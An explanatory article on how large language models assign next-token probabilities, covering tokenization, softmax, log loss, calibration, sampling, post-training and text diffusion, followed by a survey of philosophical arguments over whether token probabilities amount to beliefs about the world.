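# Large language models as probabilistic next-token predictors, and what this implies for how they represent knowledge

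## How a language model assigns probabilities to text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The software around the model picks one word or fragment according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer ends. Companies train these networks on enormous collections of writing, much of it from the web, in which the word or fragment that came next is already known.

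A language model assigns token probabilities, which measure how likely it is to write a certain token (a word, part of a word or symbol) or string of tokens. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might give 0.8 to "Canberra" and 0.1 to "Sydney", since people write both. Someone who reads the 0.8 probably wants an event probability, which is how likely it is that Canberra is the capital, however anyone phrases it. If a user asks the model how sure it is, it may write "99%", which matches neither probability. Researchers disagree about how these numbers relate to each other, and much of the disagreement is about what training rewards.

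### Tokens and scores

Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, argues against using whole words as a model's units because people keep coining new ones, so no finite list covers the language. Most developers use byte-pair encoding instead. The algorithm starts from single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. This keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces, such as "ech", "id" and "na" for "echidna" (Williamson, 2026, *AI and humanity's long conversation*). The network receives these tokens rather than their letters, which is why models miscounted the r's in "strawberry" for years.

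The network ends in a layer that produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into a next-token distribution, a list of probabilities that sums to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and V is the size of the vocabulary. If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their total is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. No token ever gets a probability of exactly zero. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores doesn't change them.

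The softmax output sums to 1 whatever the scores are. Even an untrained network with random weights produces a valid probability distribution (close to uniform, as Williamson notes). So we can infer very little from the fact that a model outputs "probabilities", because any meaning they have comes from training.

USC's classroom exercise *What Could the Model Have Said?* uses a small open model, TinyLlama, to show students these lists of candidate next tokens. The prompt "The most important thing about education is" produces a range of candidates, several of which would make a reasonable sentence. The same mechanism produces a list for "The capital of France is" in which one candidate is much more probable than the rest.

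### From one token to a whole sentence

A next-token distribution is enough to give a probability to any string, thanks to the chain rule of probability. The probability of a string w is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on:

p(w) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … = ∏ p(wₜ | earlier tokens)

With made-up but not silly numbers, "The cat sat down." works out like this:

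| Next token | Probability given the earlier tokens | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| cat | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| sat | 0.08 | 0.00004 |
| down | 0.2 | 0.000008 |
| . | 0.4 | 0.0000032 |

That is about three in a million, which is the probability that a text begins with these five tokens. The probability that the text contains only these tokens is this number multiplied by the probability that the special end-of-text token comes next. Any long string is improbable, whether true or false, because there are many ways to begin a text and each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1. The small value is therefore no reason to doubt what the text says about the cat.

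A language model assigns probabilities one token at a time because a table with a probability for every string would be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, while the observable universe holds something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. With the chain rule, the network only has to compute a hundred lists of 50,000 numbers for any one of these strings. The rule is exact for every distribution over strings, so all the error comes from the network's estimates of the individual factors. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) notes that a next-token model could in principle put some probability on a text that never ends, but common language models meet the known conditions that rule this out.

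The other attraction is that the training data needs no labelling, because the text itself supplies the answers. *next token prediction is a misleading term*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, splits "The cat sat on the mat" into pairs of a context and the token that follows it: "The" and then "cat", "The cat" and then "sat", and so on. Every token in a corpus of trillions becomes a training example in this way. The transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current models, can also predict every token in a text in parallel during training, because the whole text is already there and each prediction uses the real tokens before it. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, credits the success of the approach largely to this parallelism. When writing new text, the model has to produce tokens one at a time, since token 50 must exist before it can predict token 51. Williamson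 points out that this is why companies charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

A language model outputs a distribution rather than a single best guess because the context usually leaves the continuation open. Williamson contrasts the opening of a 1909 children's book on algebra, about a monkey named Genius, with a proof from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry. In the children's book, a reader can only guess at the hidden word. In the proof, the hidden token is almost certainly a symbol for a point, and a reader who knows some geometry and has seen the previous page can be nearly sure which one. A good next-token distribution should therefore be wide for the children's book and narrow for the proof, and narrowing it for the proof requires mathematics. Williamson uses this example to argue against the view that prediction is merely a statistical game.

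In 1948, long before large language models, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used probabilities to generate a series of approximations to English. Picking letters by their overall frequency gave gibberish. Picking each letter by how often it follows the previous two gave strings like "IN NO IST LAT WHEY", which look pronounceable. For pairs of words, he opened a book at a random page, read until he found the current word, wrote down the word after it, and repeated with another book. Shannon thought going further would take enormous labour, and for counting he was right. Williamson searched the web for the phrase "tickled an echidna" and found no occurrence, although any English speaker can read it. A method that counts past occurrences has no data on such a phrase, and most longer phrases are like that. Count-based models were still good enough for machine translation in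 the 2000s, with tables of more than a billion five-word sequences. Neural networks instead compute probabilities from learned features of the context, so they can use what they learned from similar phrases to handle one that nobody has written. The transformer, introduced in 2017, made this work at scale.

### Log loss and honest frequencies

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. The standard score for each prediction is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.693 for 0.5 (using natural logarithms), and 4.6 for 0.01. The five tokens of the cat sentence have a total loss of 12.65, or an average of 2.53 each. Researchers often report the exponential of that average, called perplexity. Here it is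 about 12.6, as if the model had been choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens at every step. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights to lower the average loss.

Suppose that in some context 70% of continuations say A and 30% say B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 pays, on average,

−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 = 0.611

A bolder model that gives A a probability of 0.9 does better whenever A turns up, and A usually does. But it pays −ln 0.1 = 2.303 each time B turns up, and its average is

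−0.7 × ln 0.9 − 0.3 × ln 0.1 = 0.765

If the true frequency is 0.7, a forecast of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693, and the forecast with the lowest average loss is 0.7. More generally, let p be the true frequency and q the forecast. The average loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q, which is zero only at q = p, where the loss is lowest.

A scoring rule is called proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The other well-known proper rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). In the same example, its average penalty is 0.21 for saying 0.7 and 0.25 for saying 0.9. A small change can make a rule improper. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, it would average 0.42 for saying 0.7, 0.34 for 0.9, and only 0.30 for 1.0, so the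 best strategy would be to exaggerate as much as possible. Grading only on whether answers are right has a similar defect, because a forecaster at 0.51 and one at 0.99 get the same mark.

So log loss rewards honest probabilities about which text comes next, whether or not that text is true. Wagner and Abend state formally that the ideal model under this loss recovers exactly the distribution that generated the data. If seven in ten pages that contain a certain phrase go on to repeat a myth, the model minimizes its pretraining loss by giving the myth a probability of 0.7 after that phrase.

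Real models only approach the ideal. Most contexts occur once in the corpus, so there is usually no 70% to look up, and the network has to get its figure by treating similar contexts alike. How closely it succeeds depends, quite predictably, on scale. Williamson gives the usual form of the scaling law:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

L is the average loss, N the number of weights, D the amount of training data, and the rest are constants that researchers fit to experiments. More weights and more data shrink the last two terms but don't change L∞, the entropy of the text itself. Even a perfect predictor would have this much loss, because writers could have continued the text differently. In the 70/30 example, the entropy is 0.611.

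### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. That confidence can be the token probability of the answer, a number or phrase the model writes as part of its answer (stated confidence), or the share of answers to a repeated question that agree in meaning with the most common one (sampled confidence). A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly calibrated by another, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete without the measure used.

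Say a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against the model's confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The two points here, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), fall below it, so the model is overconfident. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each gap weighted by its share of the answers, which here gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. In practice, confidences take many different values, so evaluators first sort them into bins, such as ten of equal width, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

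It also depends on having enough questions. A model with a true 90% success rate would miss at least one of five questions about 41% of the time, so the top row of the table is not evidence of overconfidence.

A low expected calibration error is desirable, but a model can achieve it even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got six out of ten right. A second model that gave the same ten answers with 60% confidence in each would have an expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. The first model's confidence is more informative, because its 90% answers were right twice as often as its 60% answers. The Brier score, like other proper scoring rules, penalizes both poor calibration and uninformative confidence. It is 0.225 for the first model and 0.240 for the second, where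 lower is better.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can study a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes text, as well as its output. In a transformer, each token starts as a long list of numbers, called a vector. A stack of layers updates the vectors, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the last layer converts them into scores. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity off these activations. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) took the vectors at layer 28 of a 32-layer model, Llama 2 7B, and trained a linear probe (a weighted sum) on 100,000 tokens to predict the tokens up to three steps after the one the model was about to produce. The probe did better on the chat version of Llama 2 than on the version with pretraining only, when each was writing its own text. Such results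 show that the activations contain information that is easy to extract. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to alter the activations and measure how the output changes.

### Sampling and temperature

The network outputs only the probability distribution. Separate, much simpler code then chooses a token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the distribution, so it chooses a token with probability 0.2 one time in five on average.

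Most systems add a temperature setting, which divides every score by a number T before the softmax. For the scores 2, 1 and 0 from earlier:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Low temperature sharpens the distribution and high temperature flattens it, but neither changes the order of the tokens or what the network has learned. Other settings cut off the tail of the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, such as 0.9. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Training with log loss optimizes only the distribution at temperature 1 with no cut-offs, so an estimate of a model's confidence based on repeated sampling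 at temperature 0.5 partly reflects the temperature setting.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the learned distribution from the particular samples a user sees. Lin argues that the complaint that language models can only produce the average of the internet confuses the two, since bland output mostly reflects low temperature, cautious system prompts and later training. The USC exercise illustrates the distinction by letting students go back to any word of a generated sentence, click on an alternative, and watch the rest come out differently. A network can compute where the sentence is heading at each step even though each word is drawn at random, and the probe results from Llama 2 suggest at least a little of this. The conclusion in the exercise's handout, that coherent text is an effect of chaining and no evidence of a plan, is therefore premature.

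### From base model to assistant

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Williamson compares it to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, liable to produce insults, lies or gibberish about as often as its training text does. Base models are awkward to use. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", one may well answer, or it may produce four more quiz questions, because many web pages are lists of quiz questions.

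Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect instructions paired with good responses and continue training the model on them. The log loss is the same, but Wagner and Abend observe that the target has changed. Because the collection contains only helpful responses, the model now learns to match the frequencies in a curated set rather than those in text at large.

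Next comes reinforcement learning. The model writes complete responses, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scores may come from a second model that imitates human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting distribution. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) studies a simplified version of this and finds that post-training amounts to reweighting the pretrained distribution according to the estimated reward. In the textbook form of that result, the new probability is proportional to

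old probability × exp(reward / λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Say the base model gives 0.3 to answering the question about Australia and 0.7 to continuing the quiz. Let the answer earn a reward of 1 and the quiz 0, with λ = 0.5. The answer's weight becomes 0.3 × e² = 2.22 against 0.7 for the quiz, and its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.76. The web did not change, and neither did Australia. The number moved because people prefer answers. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.25, it climbs to 0.96, which gives some idea of why rewards push probabilities toward certainty.

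Li and colleagues compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with their RLHF versions on nine collections of text, and the RLHF versions consistently predicted the text worse. This is unsurprising for encyclopedia articles and news, but it also held for assistant conversations, the sort of text that RLHF models are supposed to produce. Further training on each collection did not close the gap. When the RLHF models were continuing their own output, their top token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, against well below 0.7 for the base models. The RLHF models also repeated phrases from one response to the next. Across a hundred responses to the same prompt, the most common 10-gram (a phrase of roughly ten words) appeared in 60 on average. These are old models, and the sizes of the effects may well differ in current ones, but the direction is what one would expect from RLHF.

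An assistant still computes a score for every token, a softmax turns the scores into a distribution, and the software picks one token at a time, but the distribution no longer estimates how text continues. A probability of 0.9 from a base model estimates how often text like this continues with that token, whereas a 0.9 from an assistant is how often that particular assistant, at temperature 1, would write the token at that point. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the model in reinforcement learning terms as a policy, with the text so far as a state, the next token as an action, and the whole response as a trajectory. According to the LessWrong essay, a model that has been through reinforcement learning isn't trying to "predict" any specific token in a meaningful sense.

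People also use the phrase dismissively, as in "just a next-token predictor", and critics of this usage have the stronger argument. Lin agrees that the phrase describes the mechanism accurately but denies that it fully describes what a deployed system can do. One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, a language model with access to genomics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The blogger Scott Alexander adds, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, that an objective describes how training shaped a network but doesn't specify what the network computes. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people doing sums are not thinking about reproduction. These arguments don't establish what an assistant's token probabilities are useful for, though. Even if a model reaches a probability of 0.9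 through sophisticated computation, that doesn't make 0.9 the chance that its answer is true.

### Text diffusion

A text-diffusion model is trained to restore corrupted text. Instead of writing from left to right, it starts with fully corrupted text and restores it in several passes. According to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), most such models corrupt text by replacing tokens with a blank marker, while Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma replaces them with random tokens from the vocabulary. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model fills a block of 256 positions with random tokens and refines them all together, in about 12 passes on average. In each pass, it outputs a probability distribution for every position, keeps the tokens it predicts with high confidence, and replaces the rest with new random tokens.

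These are still distributions over tokens, but multiplying their probabilities no longer gives the exact probability of a string. Within one pass, the model samples the token at each position independently of the tokens it samples at the others. If a two-token gap could hold "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, independent sampling produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time, and later passes have to correct these errors.

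Diffusion models are attractive because they are fast. DiffusionGemma generates around 1,500 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the company's commercial model Mercury 3, released in October 2026, outperforms small fast models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 while running four to eight times faster. Left-to-right models still dominate, as Google DeepMind's own report acknowledges, but the two designs can be combined. DiffusionGemma began as an ordinary left-to-right model, Gemma 4, and can still write that way with a small loss of quality. Liu (2026), in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, uses diffusion only to draw several tokens at once from a distribution that an ordinary next-token model defines, so the chain rule still gives the probabilities.

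## Arguments over whether word probabilities are beliefs about the world

Researchers often read a language model's token probabilities as estimates of how likely things are. Wagner and Abend argue against this in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for ICML 2026. They say it relies on two unjustified assumptions: that what people write matches what is true, and that good predictions and good estimates of the odds assign the same probabilities. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has any beliefs for its probabilities to express.

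### Three distributions for one coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone gives a language model a prompt about the next toss. The right probability for the token "heads" depends on what the model is for.

A model that imitates text about a coin flip should produce "heads" as often as writers do in that context. Statisticians call this distribution estimation. A source distribution p_S(y | x) generates the text, and the ideal model p_θ equals it. The definition does not include the coin's actual odds of landing heads. Models lean towards "heads" even when the prompt describes the coin as fair, so a model that imitates text might give "heads" a probability of 0.75.

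A model that has to give one answer faces a different task, response prediction. It needs a function f(x) that returns a single y with the lowest expected loss. If the loss counts wrong answers, the best function is

f(x) = argmax p(y | x)

which always returns heads and is right 60% of the time. A model that said heads on 60% of occasions and tails on the rest would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. So a good guesser gives "heads" a probability of 1, although the chance of heads is only 0.6.

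Someone deciding whether to bet wants the 0.6. Wagner and Abend call this target distribution estimation, where the aim is to learn one distribution (here the odds of the event) from data that came from another (here what people wrote). They match each task to a kind of training and prompting:

| Task | Ideal output for the coin | Training | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate text | "heads" as often as writers put it, say 0.75 | Pretraining | Text to continue, no instruction |
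| Give the best guess | "heads" with probability 1 | Instruction tuning | A question, perhaps after some examples |
| Report the odds | The written answer "60% heads" | Instruction tuning | A request for the probability |

Pretraining alone can also recover the odds, but only from unusual data. If the training text were a complete log of tosses by someone who saw each one and wrote it down faithfully, the token probability of "heads" would approach 0.6. For other text, Wagner and Abend imagine an agent who has beliefs b about the coin and several possible ways f of turning them into words. The probability of answer y after prompt x is then

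p(y | x) = Σ p(f | x) × p(f(b) = y)

with the sum running over the ways f. When the agent hasn't seen the toss, this equals the odds only if the agent's estimate is correct and the agent also picks heads 60% of the time. People who want to be right don't do the latter.

A model can give the same word two different probabilities without being inconsistent. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often writers continue that way. If the prompt instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to follow, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, provided it is the most common continuation. Hu and Levy, who compared the two kinds of prompt in 2023, expected a perfect model to give identical distributions. Wagner and Abend reply that the two prompts have different correct answers.

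Wagner and Abend apply the same reasoning to overconfidence. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right that Mark Bils was born on March 22, 1958, and every other date is less likely. To be right as often as possible, it should write that date every time, which makes the date's token probability close to 1. A researcher who treats that probability as the model's confidence will report a calibration failure. Wagner and Abend call treating it this way a category error, and they count the widespread findings of overconfidence as evidence for their analysis. That evidence is weak, because a model that was bad at judging its own reliability would produce the same findings. Stronger evidence would be a model with inflated token probabilities that could still write down accurate odds when asked.

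### How words and the world come apart

Even a model that imitated text perfectly would give poor probabilities for events, partly because one answer can be worded in many ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give most of the probability to "Bathtub", which is a correct answer but isn't on the list. The rare phrase "Whirlpool bath" can then get less probability than "Puddle". For the same reason, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

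Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". With invented numbers, "Whirlpool bath" might go from 0.00001 after the neutral phrase to 0.002 after the question, a ratio of 200, while "Puddle" goes from 0.001 to 0.01, a ratio of 10. On the largest GPT-3 model, this scoring raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easy half of ARC, another science test. The ratio measures how much the question raises an answer's probability, and is not itself a probability. It helps in choosing an answer but not in deciding how far to trust it.

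*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) works out when the competition can change which option wins. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and all strings outside the list share 0.1, then moving the whole 0.1 to the runner-up would not change the winner. The competition can change the winner only when the strings outside the list have more total probability than the gap between the top two options. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning. This works for "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", but Wagner and Abend point out that nobody knows which group "probably heads" belongs in.

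Writers also leave out what readers already know. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google Books. They asked crowdworkers to rate how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colors, and compared the ratings with text and with the language models of the time, such as GPT-2. In Google Books, a color word came before the name of an object with one typical color about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for objects that can be any color, such as shirts and cars. The models' color distributions were closer to those in the text than to the human ratings. Models trained on images as well as text matched the ratings better, though not perfectly.

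These models are several generations old, and the banana figure counts only colors that come directly before the noun. Writers who begin a sentence with "Most bananas are" may well go on to say "yellow". Text does contain the ordinary color of bananas, but a model has to learn which contexts state it. A better model could learn this from the same text, so reporting bias distorts token probabilities without setting a fixed limit on what a text-only model can know.

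People also repeat things that are false, so neither an answer's popularity nor its frequency in text is the probability that it is true. In a 2022 survey of American adults, roughly 80% said that the Earth is round, 10% said it is flat and 10% were unsure. A model that matched these shares would give about one user in ten the confident answer that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend would prefer an answer that describes the split and explains which view the scientific evidence supports. The share of people who hold a view can also be lower than the probability that it is true. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, although only around 60 of them agree with it.

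### What makes a reported probability sound?

Wagner and Abend's remedy is to have the model write the probability as part of its answer, which they call second-order prediction. A model that aims for accuracy has to exaggerate when it can only name a side of the coin, but it can accurately answer "60%" when asked for the odds. The conference abstract, *Position*, calls this "the only theoretically sound method". The May 2026 preprint makes a more careful claim and also allows for a separate estimator trained for the purpose, which is roughly what the research organization LawZero intends its Predictor to be.

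The model produces a stated probability such as "60%" from its next-token distribution, like any other string of tokens. After pretraining, that distribution matches the percentages people write in similar contexts. After training on human preferences, it favors the percentages that raters like. Neither process checks the number against what happened. A developer could add that check with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which over many tosses would push the model towards the accurate figure. Wagner and Abend attribute poor reports to limits of the model's knowledge or reasoning, rather than of the objective. That is true only if the objective scores reports in this way, which ordinary post-training doesn't have to do.

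In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) repeat earlier researchers' warning that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. A model that has read thousands of weather forecasts may write "70% chance of rain" exactly when a calibrated forecaster would, so it will rain on 70% of those days. Good scores on such forecasts give no assurance about questions on which the model had no forecaster to copy. Wagner and Abend admit that written probabilities are often poorly calibrated in practice, though they cite work that found them better calibrated than token probabilities. Their argument establishes that a written report is the right kind of answer to a question about odds, but tests are needed to show how accurate such reports are.

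### Could a token predictor have beliefs about anything but tokens?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's sentences, strictly speaking, have no meaning. They start with how human sentences get their meaning. Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is and would naturally take "bat" to mean the equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye take to show that her intention decides what "bat" meant. More generally, they argue, countless conventions could govern the same marks or sounds, so a speaker must somehow latch on to one set. Someone who says "There is something in the boot" may be talking about footwear or the back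 of a car, depending on which variety of English she is speaking.

These intentions don't have to be conscious. Sita only needs inner states that stand for things in the world and explain what she says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even these. The tokenizer splits text for efficiency, whether or not the pieces carry meaning. The transformer then processes vectors, which could just as well represent amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. Its training consists entirely of predicting tokens. They conclude that any implicit beliefs a model might have would be about statistical correlations between tokens.

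Part of this case rests on claims about how the networks work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning is intended, but this is true only at the input. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the vector may start with features of both animals and sports, then lose the animal features in later layers if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model asked for directions from Jackson Heights to New York University has no memories of either place, only of which tokens occur together. Researchers can test this by looking for internal states that represent the places and altering them.

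Hattiangadi and Schoubye also disagree with the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen about whether a language model's words refer to things. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. She knows nothing true about Peano, but her sentence is still about him, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think language models get their words in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. This dispute is harder to test, because no measurement will show whether reference requires such an intention.

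Whether word probabilities are beliefs matters little to whether people can trust a model's output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from that output. A thermometer has no intentions, but its readings are still useful if they track the temperature.

### What the training objective leaves open

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that a model trained to predict tokens need not represent only tokens, because representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text. Some internal grasp of physics, for example, helps in predicting the words of a physics textbook. If so, training selects for states that track physical facts, much as evolution selected for toads with states that track small, dark, moving things, because those toads caught more flies.

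This establishes only that models could represent the world. To argue that they do, Goldstein and Levinstein review the conditions philosophers have set for representation. Among other things, a state should carry information about its object and help cause behavior. Researchers can test for the information with a probe and for the causal role by editing the state. Some networks have passed both tests, including small ones that develop belief states about the process behind their training data.

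Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort the mechanisms that researchers have found into three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if one internal feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts, and principled understanding replaces a store of separate facts with a rule that generates them. As an example of the first level, Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model output statements that it was the bridge.

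Beckmann and Queloz add that the same network can contain sophisticated mechanisms alongside memorized phrases and shallow shortcuts, so "does the model understand?" is a poor question to ask about a whole model. The model may give a probability of 0.9 both to an answer based on an organized representation of the subject and to an answer to another question based on a familiar string of words.

Representing something is also not enough for believing it. On one influential view, a system has beliefs if they are part of the best explanation of its behavior, which requires the behavior to be reasonably stable. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs, because small changes in a prompt can produce very different answers. They suggest in reply that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own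 beliefs, or that the model might have stable beliefs but not always say what it believes. The second reply can explain away any inconsistency, so it needs independent evidence of what the model believes. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that many theories of belief apply more easily to language agents, which are programs that use a language model and store their plans and observations as written text. The candidates for a language agent's beliefs are these stored sentences, which anyone can read.

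### Must a good predictor know the subject?

Williamson goes further than Goldstein and Levinstein, claiming that a system which is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". His example is predicting a hidden symbol in a geometry proof. The argument is plausible for a symbol that nobody could work out without geometry, but a low average loss doesn't show that a model can predict such symbols. For example, if one token in fifty depends on the geometry, and understanding raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.99, the loss on that token falls by ln(0.99 / 0.25) = 1.38, but the average loss over all fifty tokens falls by only 0.028.

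Memorization is the other difficulty. Williamson's proof comes from a famous textbook, so a model may have seen it many times. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would predict its stored text perfectly without understanding anything. New problems are a better test. Keller and Eisenmann cite the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where language models performed at gold-medal level. A table of old answers cannot explain that performance, although developers had also trained such models with methods beyond next-token prediction.

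Williamson's argument also leaves open how the model uses the information it has learned. To predict text from a flat-Earth forum, it needs to represent what the members believe and how they argue. It may also represent the Earth's real shape, but in that context log loss rewards it for assigning a high probability to "flat".

### A model as an imitator of many speakers

A model trained on the writing of millions of people may have no single point of view. *Simulators*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture (2022), describes GPT as a simulator of the characters that appear in its text. Some of these characters have goals and beliefs, but the simulator doesn't have to share them.

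Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds develop a related idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) by comparing a chatbot to a player in a game of 20 questions. A human player picks an object and answers questions about it. The chatbot, they argue, never picks one. It gives answers that fit some set of objects, and each answer shrinks the set. In the same way, it maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. (A current reasoning model could write down an object in its hidden working before the game begins. If the software keeps that note, the model has picked one.)

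On this view, a token probability is an average over possible speakers. Say a prompt about the shape of the Earth could come from a science teacher (weight 0.7, writes "round" with probability 0.99), a joker (0.2 and 0.5) or a believer in a flat Earth (0.1 and 0.02). The model's probability for "round" is

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.795

None of the three speakers is 79.5% sure of the answer. If the prompt also contained "as I tell my students every year", the weights might shift to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, raising the probability to 0.96. The formula has the same structure as Wagner and Abend's sum over an agent's ways of answering. It also explains some of the instability that troubles Goldstein and Levinstein, since a small change of wording can change who seems to be speaking.

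Scott Alexander's *janus simulators* describes giving up the assumption that post-training gives the model one voice, in favor of the idea that ChatGPT is still a simulator, now playing a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. If this is right, "I'm fairly sure" may simply be what that character would say. The risk is that this view can fit any answer, since a false one can be attributed to an ignorant character and a true one to an expert. The view is informative only if researchers can identify the character before the answer appears, and *Role-Play with Large Language Models* explicitly avoids claiming that the network represents its characters anywhere.

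### Is there a confidence to measure?

Keeling and Street ask whether language models have credences, or degrees of belief. They argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence usually mean it literally, since many of them want honest models, and honesty requires that a statement match the model's internal state. They consider it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. Probes can distinguish true statements from false ones better than chance, but the state a probe detects could correlate with truth without being a belief, and a belief might be all-or-nothing.

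Keeling and Street also conclude that common measurements might miss credences even if models have them. A model's stated confidence is randomly sampled, so the same model may write 95% one time and 90% the next. Repeated sampling averages out this randomness, and they recommend doing it at temperature 1 with no cut-off so that the settings don't distort the result. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the spread of answers follow the model's credence.

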